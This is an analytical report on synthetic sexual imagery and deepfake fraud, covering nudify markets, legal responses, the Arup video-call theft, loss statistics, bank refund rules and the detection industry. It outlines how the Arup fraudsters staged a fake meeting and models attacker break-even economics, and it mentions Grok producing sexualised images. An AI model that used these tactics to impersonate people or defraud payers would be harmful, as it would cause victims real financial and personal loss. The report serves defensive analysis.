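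The study shows no lasting fall in the deepfake sections in the five months after the vote, which is discouraging. It can't show whether the 48-hour rule works, because the data end in September 2025, more than seven months before the rule took effect. The rule's prospects on these three sites look mixed. Website B appears to honour removal requests, Website A appears to ignore them, and posts on 4chan vanish within days, often before anyone could process a request.

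Earlier closures provide better evidence of displacement. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, and many of the forum's members moved there. In 2019 the operators of DeepNude, an early undressing app, withdrew it within hours of press coverage, and dozens of nudifiers have since replaced it. The closure of MrDeepFakes does not seem to have hurt nudifiers, since Indicator counted slightly more visits to ten of the biggest in October 2025 than six months earlier.

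### Fiverr and Civitai

Sellers may also have moved to ordinary marketplaces. For *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a paper for a security workshop in February 2026, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman searched Fiverr, a site where freelancers sell services. They found 593 listings for sexual AI content, which Fiverr prohibits. Of these, 83% offered something that could be used to make deepfakes, such as face-swapping or generating images from a customer's photo. About a fifth offered to train a custom model, which could be a model of a particular person. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, compared with 28% in ordinary AI categories, and the most joined in July, August and November.

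Dawoud and colleagues suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes may explain these influxes, but they offer no evidence beyond the timing. They also saw only the listings live in November 2025. If Fiverr removes some prohibited listings each month, most of those still up will belong to new sellers, even without the closure in May. More than half of the listings mentioned OnlyFans, a subscription site for adult content, and many sellers offered to create a fictional model for the customer to run there. The researchers acknowledge that adverts are not proof of abuse. Still, anyone looking for a sexual deepfake of a real person could probably find a seller on Fiverr. Median prices in the AI categories were between $10 and $25, and fewer than half of the sexual listings had ever made a sale.

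The market on Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, began before MrDeepFakes closed. Users can post "bounties", or paid requests for images or models. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected all 4,847 public bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, including 289 for deepfakes of women. Only 24 of these requests were sexually explicit, though an image model made for a harmless request can also produce explicit images. Explicit bounties of all kinds paid an average of $6, compared with $5.30 for other bounties. Some requesters also paid through unofficial channels, so the true averages are probably higher.

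About 60% of the bounties were for a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an existing image model to produce a particular face, body or style. Once someone has made a LoRA of a person, anyone with the file can generate any number of images of them at almost no cost.

Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but such requests continued to appear. In spring 2025 it extended the ban to the whole site, and in May it paused card payments after its mainstream payment processor withdrew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite it as an example of a platform that turned to cryptocurrency instead. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that, after the wider ban, users moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. This is the clearest case of displacement in this section, because journalists could trace the same files from one site to the other. Hugging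 Face has also removed models of celebrities, so users may have had to move the files again.

### What each measure changes

The rule from the first section, that an attack pays when p·v > c + q·F, applies separately to the people who post or order the images and to the operators who profit from them. Each measure changes a different part of that inequality.

| Measure | Whose decision | What changes | What limits the effect |
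|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban on publishing | People who post images | Chance of punishment *q* and penalty *F* rise | Many post anonymously, and making an image privately is not covered |
| Removal within 48 hours | People who post images | The value *v* of posting falls | Someone has to find the image and report it |
| Closing or seizing a site | Its users and operator | Users' cost *c* rises while they find another site; the operator loses future income, part of *v* | Other sites already exist |
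| Withdrawing hosting or card payments | The operator | *c* rises, and *v* falls as customers give up | Other hosts and cryptocurrency |
| Lawsuits and bans on tools | The operator | *q* and *F* rise | Operators abroad, and challenges in court |

Unlike the other measures, withdrawing services doesn't require a supplier to identify the operator or win a case first. MrDeepFakes had survived years of press coverage and academic study, but the loss of one supplier forced it to close. It was probably more vulnerable than a nudifier would be, because much of its value lay in its archive and its sellers' reputations, which took years to build and which customers could not take with them. A nudifier has little to lose except its name and its customers' unused credits, and its operator may already own a second site.

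Firms with a legitimate business are also easier to pressure. Civitai and Hugging Face removed models of celebrities in 2025, and Tensor.Art, a similar site, banned all adult content. Dawoud and colleagues link these decisions to pressure from legislators and payment firms. All three companies have other customers to protect, but a site that sells only fake nudes cannot drop its product, so it has a strong incentive to find another payment processor.

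Even so, many nudifiers depend on a few large companies. An Indicator audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that 62 of 85 nudify sites used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and 53 let customers log in with Google. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue expects joint action by such suppliers to disrupt the trade, but so far they have mostly acted one at a time. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are more sceptical, because dark-web markets have kept growing even though they are hard to find and take some skill to use. Pushing a trade into obscure places may therefore deter few people. But buyers on those markets are often willing to take some trouble, while a nudifier's typical customer pays for convenience and might well give up sooner.

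### Suing operators and banning tools

In August 2024 San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. Chiu's office brought the case after two of his lawyers read about teenage girls who had been victims, and later extended it to 22. By February 2026, Mantzarlis reports, the city had served papers on eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more. Eleven of the original sites had closed, "at least in California", as Chiu put it.

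Eleven closures is an achievement for one city, but it took 18 months. A site that only blocks Californians keeps the rest of its customers, and a default judgment against a company abroad may be hard to collect. Victims have a harder time than the city because they usually can't tell which site to sue. Unless public lawyers bring such cases, an operator's chance of punishment, *q*, stays close to zero.

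Few American laws cover the tools used to make synthetic NCII. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on such images, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly target technology companies. California's and New York's deal with sites that distribute the images, while Tennessee's, Arkansas's and Texas's deal with technology for making them. Tennessee makes it an offence to produce or distribute software designed for making such images. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator if somebody has used it to make them and the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The developer of a nudifier that nobody has used yet could therefore break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. If somebody has used a general image generator with weak safeguards to make such images, its developer has probably broken Arkansas's law but not Tennessee's.

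Britain's Online Safety Act also concentrates on sites that carry illegal material. The regulator, Ofcom, has fined 4chan, which disputes Ofcom's authority. Website B's administrators have promised to carry out the age checks the Act requires, while encouraging users to get round them with a VPN, which hides a user's location. The European Union has gone further and banned nudifiers themselves, from December 2026 according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor's blog.

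Minnesota passed the strictest American law in May 2026. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation, more than nine times the federal maximum. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls the previous winter. Five days before the law took effect, the company sued to block it, arguing that it restricts free speech.

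The federal Justice Department, which had seized deepfake sites in June, backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos. The trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to ask. He wrote that the state was responding to "undisputed harm" (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). xAI told the court that its image tool has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users who it says evaded them.

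Opposition to the law extends beyond companies that sell image generators. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps and Grok but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Because the law targets what a tool can do, it might also cover harmless uses, such as an adult performer commissioning AI nudes of herself. A law like Tennessee's, limited to software designed for abuse, seems more likely to survive in court. It would cover dedicated nudify sites, whose owners are hard to find, but would probably miss general tools such as Grok, whose owner is easy to find and can afford a fine.

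## The Arup video call and fraud by cloned voice and face

Unlike a nudifier's customer, a fraudster using a cloned voice or face gains nothing unless someone who can send money believes the fake. In the best-known theft of this kind, fraudsters took HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm.

### One meeting and fifteen transfers

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the office's finance department received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, it concerned a "secret transaction". Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had doubts but put them aside after a video meeting with the supposed finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes.

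The fakes were simpler than they sound, because nobody had to run a convincing one live. Baron Chan, a senior police officer, told reporters he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add voices, Global News reported. China Daily (2024) reported that the voices were pre-recorded and the fakes avoided long conversations. The false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving transfer instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

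The employee judged the callers by their faces and voices, which matched people he knew, but the attackers controlled both. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging $1.7 million each. He discovered the fraud when he contacted head office, and police received a report on 29 January.

The same call to head office before the first transfer would have saved all the money. If the transfers were of similar size, a call after the fifth would still have saved two thirds of it. Requiring a second person outside the meeting to approve large payments would probably have worked too. Asking an unexpected question during the meeting might also have worked, because recordings can't respond to one. That defence is weaker now that software can change a face or voice during a live call.

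Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. In a statement to CNN quoted in ITV News' *British engineering giant Arup victim of £20m deepfake scam* (2024), the firm added that its financial stability was unaffected. It declined to confirm the size of the loss. Police had made no arrests by then, and no later arrest or recovery of the money seems to have become public.

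A larger theft in 2026 apparently involved no deepfake. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who sent $36.3 million for a fictitious acquisition after scammers impersonated the company's chairman on WhatsApp. At Arup, the deepfake probably did make the difference, because the message alone had made the employee suspicious.

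### What the fraudster pays and keeps

Cloning tools cost little. Global News notes that a believable voice clone once took extensive recordings and now takes a few seconds of speech, and commercial cloning subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Labour costs much more, because somebody has to learn who reports to whom, find recordings, write the script and keep the victim talking. Some gangs hardly pay for labour at all. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run cryptocurrency investment scams.

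Fraudsters then have to move the money before a bank freezes it. They usually send it through mule accounts, whose owners lend or sell the use of them. Yu (2026), in *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*, describes an unrelated case involving the same sum that Arup lost. Police arrested 69 suspects, or one for every HK$2.9 million (about $370,000). Paying that many helpers leaves the attacker's gain from a success, *v* in the attack rule, well below the victim's loss.

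Reliable success rates don't seem to exist, because people report the calls that worked but rarely the ones that failed. We can still use the rule in reverse to find the success rate at which an attack breaks even. All the amounts in this table are invented except Arup's loss. The first row assumes that launderers take half.

| Attack | Attacker keeps, if it works | Cost per attempt, including expected punishment | Success rate needed |
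|---|---|---|---|
| Fake executive meeting, Arup-sized | $12.8 million | $150,000 | 1.2% |
| Family-emergency call | $5,000 | $25 | 0.5% |
| Fake job applicant | $40,000 | $100 | 0.25% |

On these numbers, a gang could fail at 80 companies and still make an overall profit by succeeding at the next. But it would need enough money to survive the failures, which favours organised groups. A scammer who phones people about fake family emergencies needs little capital, and bad luck averages out over hundreds of calls.

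The risk of punishment, however, rises with the number of calls. If each call carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting caught, a gang that made 1,000 calls would have a 63% chance of getting caught at least once. Gangs therefore have good reason to call from another country or to hire callers they can easily replace. *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams* (Yau, 2026) reports 61 arrests over 54 cases with combined losses of more than HK$31 million, or about US$74,000 a case.

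Those cases mostly involved "guess who I am" calls, an old trick in which the caller gets the victim to name a relative or friend and then plays that person. The trick is an alternative to voice cloning because the victim supplies the identity. A clone is worth adding only if the rise in the success rate, times the money kept, exceeds the extra cost. If a clone lifts the success rate of a family-emergency call from 1% to 2%, it adds $50 to the average return on each call. The software costs almost nothing, but finding a grandchild's voice online and linking it to the right grandmother's phone number might take an hour. In an Arup-sized theft, a one-point rise is worth $128,000, enough to pay for weeks of preparation. This may be why cloned voices have not replaced cruder calls, although software that automates the research would lower the cost of using them.

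Fake job applicants want a salary, access to the employer's network, or both. The FBI describes interviews in which the candidate's lips don't quite match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. It also reports that North Korea has sent out thousands of people to get remote IT jobs under false pretences, and that some have stolen company data. The $40,000 in the table represents a few months' pay, less the cost of doing the job. Stolen data could be worth far more. This fraud is harder to spot than the others because the victim receives real work for the money and may be satisfied with it.

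### What the loss figures count

The most widely quoted figure is the FBI's $893 million in losses from AI-related complaints in 2025. The FBI counts any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. That presumably includes people who lost money to a fake fund promising AI trading, even if a human wrote every message, but it leaves out victims who never suspected that the voice they heard was synthetic. The total therefore includes some losses it shouldn't and misses others, both by unknown amounts.

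| Type of AI-related complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 |

The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for scams that trick companies into misdirecting payments, including scams by phone or video call. AI-related cases made up 1% of the $3.05 billion lost. One theft the size of Arup's would equal 85% of those AI-related losses, so either such thefts are rare in America, or companies don't report them or don't mention AI when they do. Losses to family-emergency calls came to just over $5 million, a fifth of what Arup lost in a week.

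The employment row is a poor measure of fraud by fake applicants. The FBI discusses them under that heading, but it defines employment fraud as a person losing money, or laundering it, in a job they wrongly believe is legitimate. Most of the $12.6 million may therefore have been lost by job seekers to fake employers. All the listed crime types together account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the total losses.

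Investment scams account for 71% of the total, and they are the hardest losses to attribute to AI. Scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, and they put faked celebrities in adverts and video calls. But investment scams of all kinds took $8.6 billion in 2025, mostly with no mention of AI. When a chatbot writes messages that a forced labourer used to type, the gang's costs fall, but some of its victims would have lost their money anyway. AI caused only the losses of people the gang would have left alone if its costs had been higher, and complaint forms cannot separate these losses from the others.

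In 2025, the security company Surfshark put worldwide losses from deepfake fraud since 2019 at $897 million, including $410 million in the first half of 2025. This total doesn't confirm the FBI's figure, because Surfshark added up publicly reported incidents, whereas the FBI counted one year of complaints, mostly from Americans. A tally of public incidents includes large thefts like Arup's but misses most small ones. Some of Surfshark's data came from Resemble AI, which has published its own estimate of more than $200 million for the first quarter of 2025, so the two companies' estimates are not independent. Resemble AI sells both voice cloning and deepfake detection, and it gains if customers are worried.

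Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, a much-repeated figure. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all cybercrime in 2023, so the $40 billion covers all such fraud, not just the part that uses AI. Steady growth between Deloitte's two figures would give about $22 billion in 2025, when the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. The forecast has so far been fairly accurate for total losses, of which AI-related complaints were a small part.

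Bank data are more useful for measuring scams than for measuring the use of AI in them. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, recorded £461 million of authorised push payment (APP) scams through the main instant-payment system in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) counts scams by the date of the payment and leaves out business accounts, which gives about £350 million. Banks see the payment but not the conversation that led to it, so neither figure shows how many victims heard a cloned voice.

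### Who is left with the loss

American federal law requires banks to refund consumers for payments they did not authorise. A grandfather who is tricked into sending money has authorised the payment, so his bank usually owes him nothing. Companies are generally in the same position when their staff order a transfer. Arup's employee gave the instructions, which suggests the firm bore the loss unless an insurer did.

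Britain's refund rule would not have helped Arup either. It covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, and its £85,000 cap is about 0.4% of the £20 million that Arup lost. The scheme mostly deals with much smaller thefts. The Payment Systems Regulator counted 301,500 claims within the scheme's scope in the first 18 months, and victims got back £316 million, 88% of the money. The average claim was roughly £1,200. Banks rejected only 3% of claims on the ground that the customer had been careless.

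Before the rule took effect in October 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed the code returned 68% of customers' losses, while other banks returned 17%. Banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing. Frontier Economics found that scam losses in the year after the rule took effect were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall comes from differences between firms. The five that had received the most stolen money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, which would explain some of this difference. But several firms also told the evaluators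 that the prospect of paying refunds had prompted their spending, so the rule probably caused a good part of the fall.

Some of the fraud moved to scams that sent money abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses to these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Banks also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Frontier Economics' headline estimate is a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Attributing to the rule both the whole rise in international scams and a likely further fall in scams that victims have yet to report changes the range to −£4 million to £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive, because AI and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud even without the rule. That is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about how fast fraud would have grown.

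Liability also changed what banks bought. One firm outside the old code said that, after its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls, it installed new machine-learning models, checks on incoming money and a system for holding risky payments. Its losses were about 50% below forecast. Of 23 payment firms, 12 had used outside suppliers' tools since 2023, mostly to profile customers and transactions.

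These tools look for suspicious payments, and a detector of synthetic voices would do little for a bank that is not on the call. A company whose employee is in the meeting is a more natural customer for firms that sell such detectors, like Reality Defender. But such a company already bore the full loss before any refund rule, so a rule like Britain's gives it no new reason to buy. Phone networks and the platforms that carry scam adverts pay no share of the refunds. Some people Frontier Economics interviewed objected that the rule leaves out the businesses where many scams begin.

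### Calling back and waiting

The cheapest defence against someone impersonating an executive is to call the executive. If a company confirms 2,000 large payments a year by telephone, at $10 of staff time each, the calls cost $20,000 a year. They break even if they prevent one theft the size of Arup's, about $25.6 million, every 1,280 years. The check doesn't rely on a deepfake detector, so it works as well against a fake WhatsApp message as against a perfect fake video.

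Calling back to verify a request only works if people do it, and skilled fraudsters give them reasons not to. The fraudsters told Arup's employee that the transaction was secret, which made asking a colleague feel like a breach of trust. The company has to make the call compulsory, especially when a senior person says it is unnecessary, and the number has to come from the company's own directory. A family can check a suspicious call by hanging up and ringing the relative, or by agreeing on a code word in advance. A caller who insists on staying on the line, or says not to tell Mum, is trying to prevent such a check.

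Waiting helps because stolen money takes time to disappear. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze 58% of the money. Victims had reported these cases quickly enough to make them worth pursuing. British banks recovered only 16% by value, but their figure covers refundable claims in general. A city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account that the FBI had flagged a month earlier. The receiving bank queried the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

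Warning victims is sometimes enough to stop a scam. In 2025, FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were falling for cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, about $60,000 each, though it has to guess how much more they would have sent.

Delays inconvenience honest customers. Frontier Economics found that British banks' new checks had slowed some payments, mainly the riskier ones, but saw no clear sign that people were using instant payments less. Cryptocurrency, which featured in 74% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, is the harder problem. A bank cannot recall a cryptocurrency transfer, so it can step in only earlier, when the customer moves money to an exchange. Britain's refund rule does not cover that payment.

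## Reality Defender and the other firms that sell detection

Reality Defender, a New York company that sells deepfake detection, began as a non-profit research project before the 2020 American election. Ben Colman, its chief executive, and his team built a tool to catch deepfakes in the election. According to Colman, there were none to catch, and the team realised that it was several years ahead of the market. He gives this account in AWS's *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era*, a promotional article by Amazon's cloud-computing business, which hosts the company's software. Reality Defender became a company in 2021, and its customers now include JP Morgan, the consultancies Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton, and government agencies in the United States and Britain.

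### What a scan costs

Reality Defender's web app, RealScan, examines pictures, audio, video and text that users upload. Several detection models assess each file, and the app returns a verdict, a confidence score and a map of the places that look altered. It doesn't need a watermark or a provenance record. Developers can connect their own software to the same models. Large customers can also have the company scan live calls and meetings, including on Zoom and Microsoft Teams.

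Prices for the smaller plans are public. Essig's *Managing Your Plan & Billing*, a help page for Reality Defender's customers, gives the monthly prices, and AWS's *Reality Defender RealScan*, a listing in Amazon's online software shop, gives the annual ones.

| Plan | Price | Scans included | Price per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, for developers | Nothing | 50 a month | Nothing |
| Analyst, in the web app | $399 a month | 250 a month | $1.60 |
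| Developer | $399 a month | 1,000 a month | $0.40 |
| Standard, annual | $10,800 a year | 36,000 a year | $0.30 |
| Professional, annual | $25,500 a year | 120,000 a year | $0.21 |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Undisclosed |

Checking a file costs 30 cents, almost the same as making a fake nude on an automated nudifier's cheapest plan. But a company that buys detection has to pay to scan genuine files as well as fakes. In the first section's example, a detector that halves the success rate of scam calls saves $200 for each fake call it scans. At 30 cents a scan, it pays for itself if at least one call in 667 is fake. For a bank that bears only half the losses, at least one in 333 must be fake. False alarms raise both thresholds, because someone has to deal with the honest customers the detector flags.

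### Revenue and investment

Reality Defender doesn't publish its revenue, but it does announce investment, which investors hope to earn back from future sales. In October 2024 it announced that it had expanded its first large funding round to $33 million (Reality Defender, 2024). Biometric Update reported that this total includes the $15 million raised a year earlier. The bank BNY, Samsung's venture arm and Fusion Fund have since invested more, on undisclosed terms.

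According to an undated AWS article, the company has 55 staff. If each costs $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the payroll is $11 million, equal to the revenue from 431 Professional subscriptions. The company must therefore get most of its money from large negotiated contracts, investors, or both.

In September 2026 the American arm of the accounting firm KPMG bought a minority stake in Reality Defender, again for an undisclosed sum. KPMG will add the detection technology to its cyber-security and fraud-prevention services (Umesh, *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender*, 2026). Burt (2026), in *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes*, links the investment to hiring, so the company may now have more than 55 staff. Accenture made a similar arrangement in 2024, when it invested in the company and built the technology into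 what it sells to clients. Booz Allen's venture arm invested in the same round.

These investors probably examined the product more closely than an ordinary buyer could, which is some evidence in its favour in a market where buyers can't judge quality. But KPMG now gains if its clients buy detection, so it has a reason to recommend software even to a client that might need only a call-back rule to prevent a theft like Arup's.

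| Firm | What it mainly sells | Disclosed investment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pindrop | Voice authentication and fraud detection for call centres, and now checks on video meetings | $218.3 million for shares by 2024, plus a $100 million loan | More than $100 million a year from all products |
| Reality Defender | Detection in files, calls and meetings | $33 million by October 2024, later sums undisclosed | Undisclosed |
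| GetReal | Detection and identity checks for governments and large companies | $17.5 million in March 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Modulate | Software that analyses voices | $25 million in September 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Veridox | Checks on documents and pictures in insurance claims | $7.8 million by December 2026 | Undisclosed |

Pindrop, based in Atlanta, is by far the largest of these firms and the only one to give even a rough revenue figure. Its annual recurring revenue, the amount its current subscriptions bring in over a year, passed $100 million in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop surpasses $100M in annual recurring revenue, kicks off BU podcast*. In a spring 2026 interview, ION Analytics' *Pindrop could step up acquisitions in agentic security*, chief executive Vijay Balasubramaniyan put revenue only at "well north of USD 100m". He also said the company had more than 300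 staff and had brought in more cash than it spent since 2025.

Much of that revenue comes from recognising genuine customers by their voices, which Pindrop did for years before voice cloning was a common worry. Balasubramaniyan says deepfake detection won more business in its first 18 months than the older product did in its first five years, but he gives no figure for either. According to SecurityWeek's *Pindrop Security Raises $100 Million to Expand Deepfake Detection Technology* (2024), the $100 million Pindrop raised in July 2024 is a loan, not revenue, and is separate from the money investors had paid for shares.

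Pindrop's size is also a reason to doubt the larger market forecasts. Analysts cited by Deloitte expected companies to spend $15.7 billion on deepfake detection in 2026. That is well over a hundred times Pindrop's revenue, even if all its sales counted as detection.

Hive is harder to compare with the others because detection is only part of its business. *The AI “Antivirus” for Generated Content* (Guo, 2025), a presentation by Hive's chief executive, lists its deepfake detectors alongside tools that find nudity, child abuse images and celebrities' faces. Its moderation customers include Reddit and Bluesky. In December 2024 it won a contract to detect deepfakes for the US Defense Department, which MIT Technology Review valued at $2.4 million over two years. The department chose Hive from 36 firms, so the price is a rare public sign of what a demanding buyer pays.

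The newest funding is going to narrower products. Manchester-based Veridox raised $6.5 million in December 2026 to expand its checks on insurance claims. *Veridox raises $6.5M to detect AI-faked images in insurance claims* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a planned feature in which one AI agent argues that a picture is real, another argues that it is fake, and a third decides.

### The customers hold the loss

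Bank call centres are probably the best market for detection. If a fraudster phones a bank using a clone of a customer's voice and moves money, the bank usually bears the loss because the customer didn't authorise the transfer. The bank can also scan the call, since it is on the line. Pindrop counts seven of the ten largest American banks among its customers.

A fraudster can use the same voice-cloning software to call a bank or to call one of its customers in a grandchild's voice. Only the bank has a reason to buy Pindrop's product, which protects it only against calls made to the bank. When the fraudster calls the customer, the bank never hears the call, and the customer usually bears the loss.

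The other customers also bear losses themselves. An insurer pays the false claim, and Veridox lists the Canadian insurer Wawanesa and two law firms, Kennedys and DAC Beachcroft, as customers. An employer that hires a fake applicant pays the salary and may lose data too. Governments worry more about impersonation and disinformation than about money, but they have budgets for such risks. GetReal's investors include In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *GetReal Security Raises $17.5 Million to Tackle Gen-AI Threats*. The round also included the venture arms of the network equipment maker Cisco and the bank Capital One.

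People depicted in nudifiers' pictures suffer some of the worst harm but buy almost nothing from these firms. Price can't be the main reason, because Reality Defender offers 50 free scans of pictures or recordings a month, according to its *Deploy Deepfake Detection With Just Two Lines of Code*. Using the scans takes a little programming, but the main reason victims don't buy detection is that proving a picture is fake does little against depiction harm. Victims also don't need that proof to get the picture removed, because the Take It Down Act covers both real and synthetic images.

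Victims would benefit from software that finds copies of the picture so that platforms can delete them. Hive sells products of this kind, such as tools that recognise nudity or a person's likeness, but lists them separately from its deepfake detectors. Platforms buy these products, so victims depend on platforms deciding that removal is worth the cost.

### Selling to both sides

Undetectable AI sells software that rewrites AI-generated text so that it passes as human. The team behind it also runs TruthScan, which sells detection. The team can therefore sell both to students who want to hand in a chatbot's essay and to organisations that want to catch such essays. Whenever the rewriting tool improves, existing detectors work less well, and their users have a reason to buy better ones.

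The usual defence of selling both products is that people who know how to evade a detector build better ones. This has some merit, and companies do hire hackers to break into their own systems. But those hackers work for the system's owner and report what they find, while Undetectable AI sells its methods to the people the detector is supposed to catch. Nobody seems to have shown that the team weakens one product to help the other. A buyer can partly check this by rewriting some text with Undetectable AI and submitting it to TruthScan. The conflict is smaller for pictures and voices, because Undetectable AI's core business is disguising text.

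Other firms have milder versions of the conflict, including Resemble AI, which offers both voice cloning and detection. Hive sells detectors of generated pictures and video, and Biometric Update lists Midjourney and Runway, which make the generators, among Hive's moderation customers. A detection firm with such customers might hesitate to publish how often it misses their output.

Several makers of generators also offer detectors for their own output, usually free. Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark into a picture or recording as the model makes it, and a detector later looks for it. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, has a classifier that estimates whether its own software made a recording. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its image detector recognised about 98% of pictures from its own generator, DALL-E 3, but flagged only 5% to 10% of pictures from other companies' models.

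Critics can fairly call it self-serving when a company that makes a generator offers a free detector for its own output. The company can tell regulators that it has dealt with the problem, while the public still does the checking. It also decides who may use the detector and how much to reveal about the detector's failures. The more serious problem is that people may take a clean result as proof that a recording is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone checks 100 recordings, of which 50 are fake, and 15 of the fakes come from one company's generator. Even if that company's detector works perfectly, it flags only those 15 and clears the other 85, of which 35 (41%) are fake. Fraudsters can also choose a generator that adds no watermark.

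Companies that sell generators can argue that they know their own fakes best. They can mark their output before it leaves their servers, train a classifier on as many examples as they like, and keep records of which account made what. Independent firms evidently value this knowledge. Biometric Update reported that Reality Defender had made an agreement with Hume AI, which builds voice models, for early access to a new one. The two kinds of detector can also support each other. In January 2024, deepfake phone calls in Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. The detection firm Pindrop concluded that ElevenLabs' software had made the recording, and ElevenLabs' own classifier put the probability at 84%, according to Wired.

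When an AI company's detector recognises output from the company's own generator, the result is strong evidence, often better than an outsider could provide. If the detector finds nothing, a bank or newspaper still has to check for output from every other generator, and independent firms sell that service.

### Where the alarming numbers come from

In the announcement *Reality Defender Secures Strategic Investments from BNY, Samsung Next, and Fusion Fund*, Colman wrote that a deepfake attempt had occurred every five minutes in 2024 and that deepfakes made up 40% of biometric fraud. His source was Entrust, which sells identity checks, such as comparing a selfie with a passport photo when somebody opens an account. Entrust presumably counted the attempts that its own systems flagged.

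One attempt every five minutes is about 105,000 a year, but we can't tell whether that is a lot without the number of honest checks over the same period. The 40% is a share of frauds, so it can rise because deepfakes become more common or because older tricks, such as holding a printed photo up to the camera, become rarer. Fake selfies are also weak evidence about fake voices in call centres or fake faces in meetings, the main subject of Colman's announcement. For Japan, Colman cited a 243% rise reported by Sumsub, another seller of identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender secures new investments, wins innovation challenge*.

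When GetReal launched a new product in May 2026, it cited Surfshark's figures on the scale of deepfake fraud (Chowdhry, 2026, *GetReal Security*). Surfshark mainly sells VPNs, and some of its data came from Resemble AI, whose detector competes with GetReal's. A reader who sees the three companies' figures separately might think that three sources agree, when all three are probably based on some of the same incidents.

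Pindrop's own survey, published in September 2026, found that 74% of security leaders had "encountered or suspect" a deepfake attack. IT Business Net carried the press release as *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026), a headline based on another of the survey's findings. The trade press covered the survey the next day, including Pogorelec (2026) in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*. The 74% combines encounters with suspicions, so it doesn't show how many leaders had dealt with a real attack, and it could include many who had merely wondered about an odd phone call. A company that confirms every large payment by telephone could still count among the 90% without "purpose-built" defences.

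The company's counts of attacks have a similar weakness. In 2024 Balasubramaniyan told SecurityWeek that Pindrop had gone from seeing about one attack a month in 2023 to at least one a day for every customer. The number of attacks very likely rose, but such a count also rises when a firm scans more calls or improves its detector. In 2026 he told ION Analytics that one job applicant in six was fake, and that one in 47 applicants for American jobs came from North Korea, up from one in 343 the year before. ION Analytics doesn't say whose applicants he counted, and remote programming jobs at a security company would attract far more such applicants than supermarket jobs.

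Insurers' figures are better because insurers know what they refused to pay, but the figures can mislead when they appear in a vendor's story. Stanciuc's article on Veridox quotes the insurer Aviva, which uncovered more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. That total covers all suspect claims. Aviva said a growing number involved AI-generated pictures or edited documents, but not how many.

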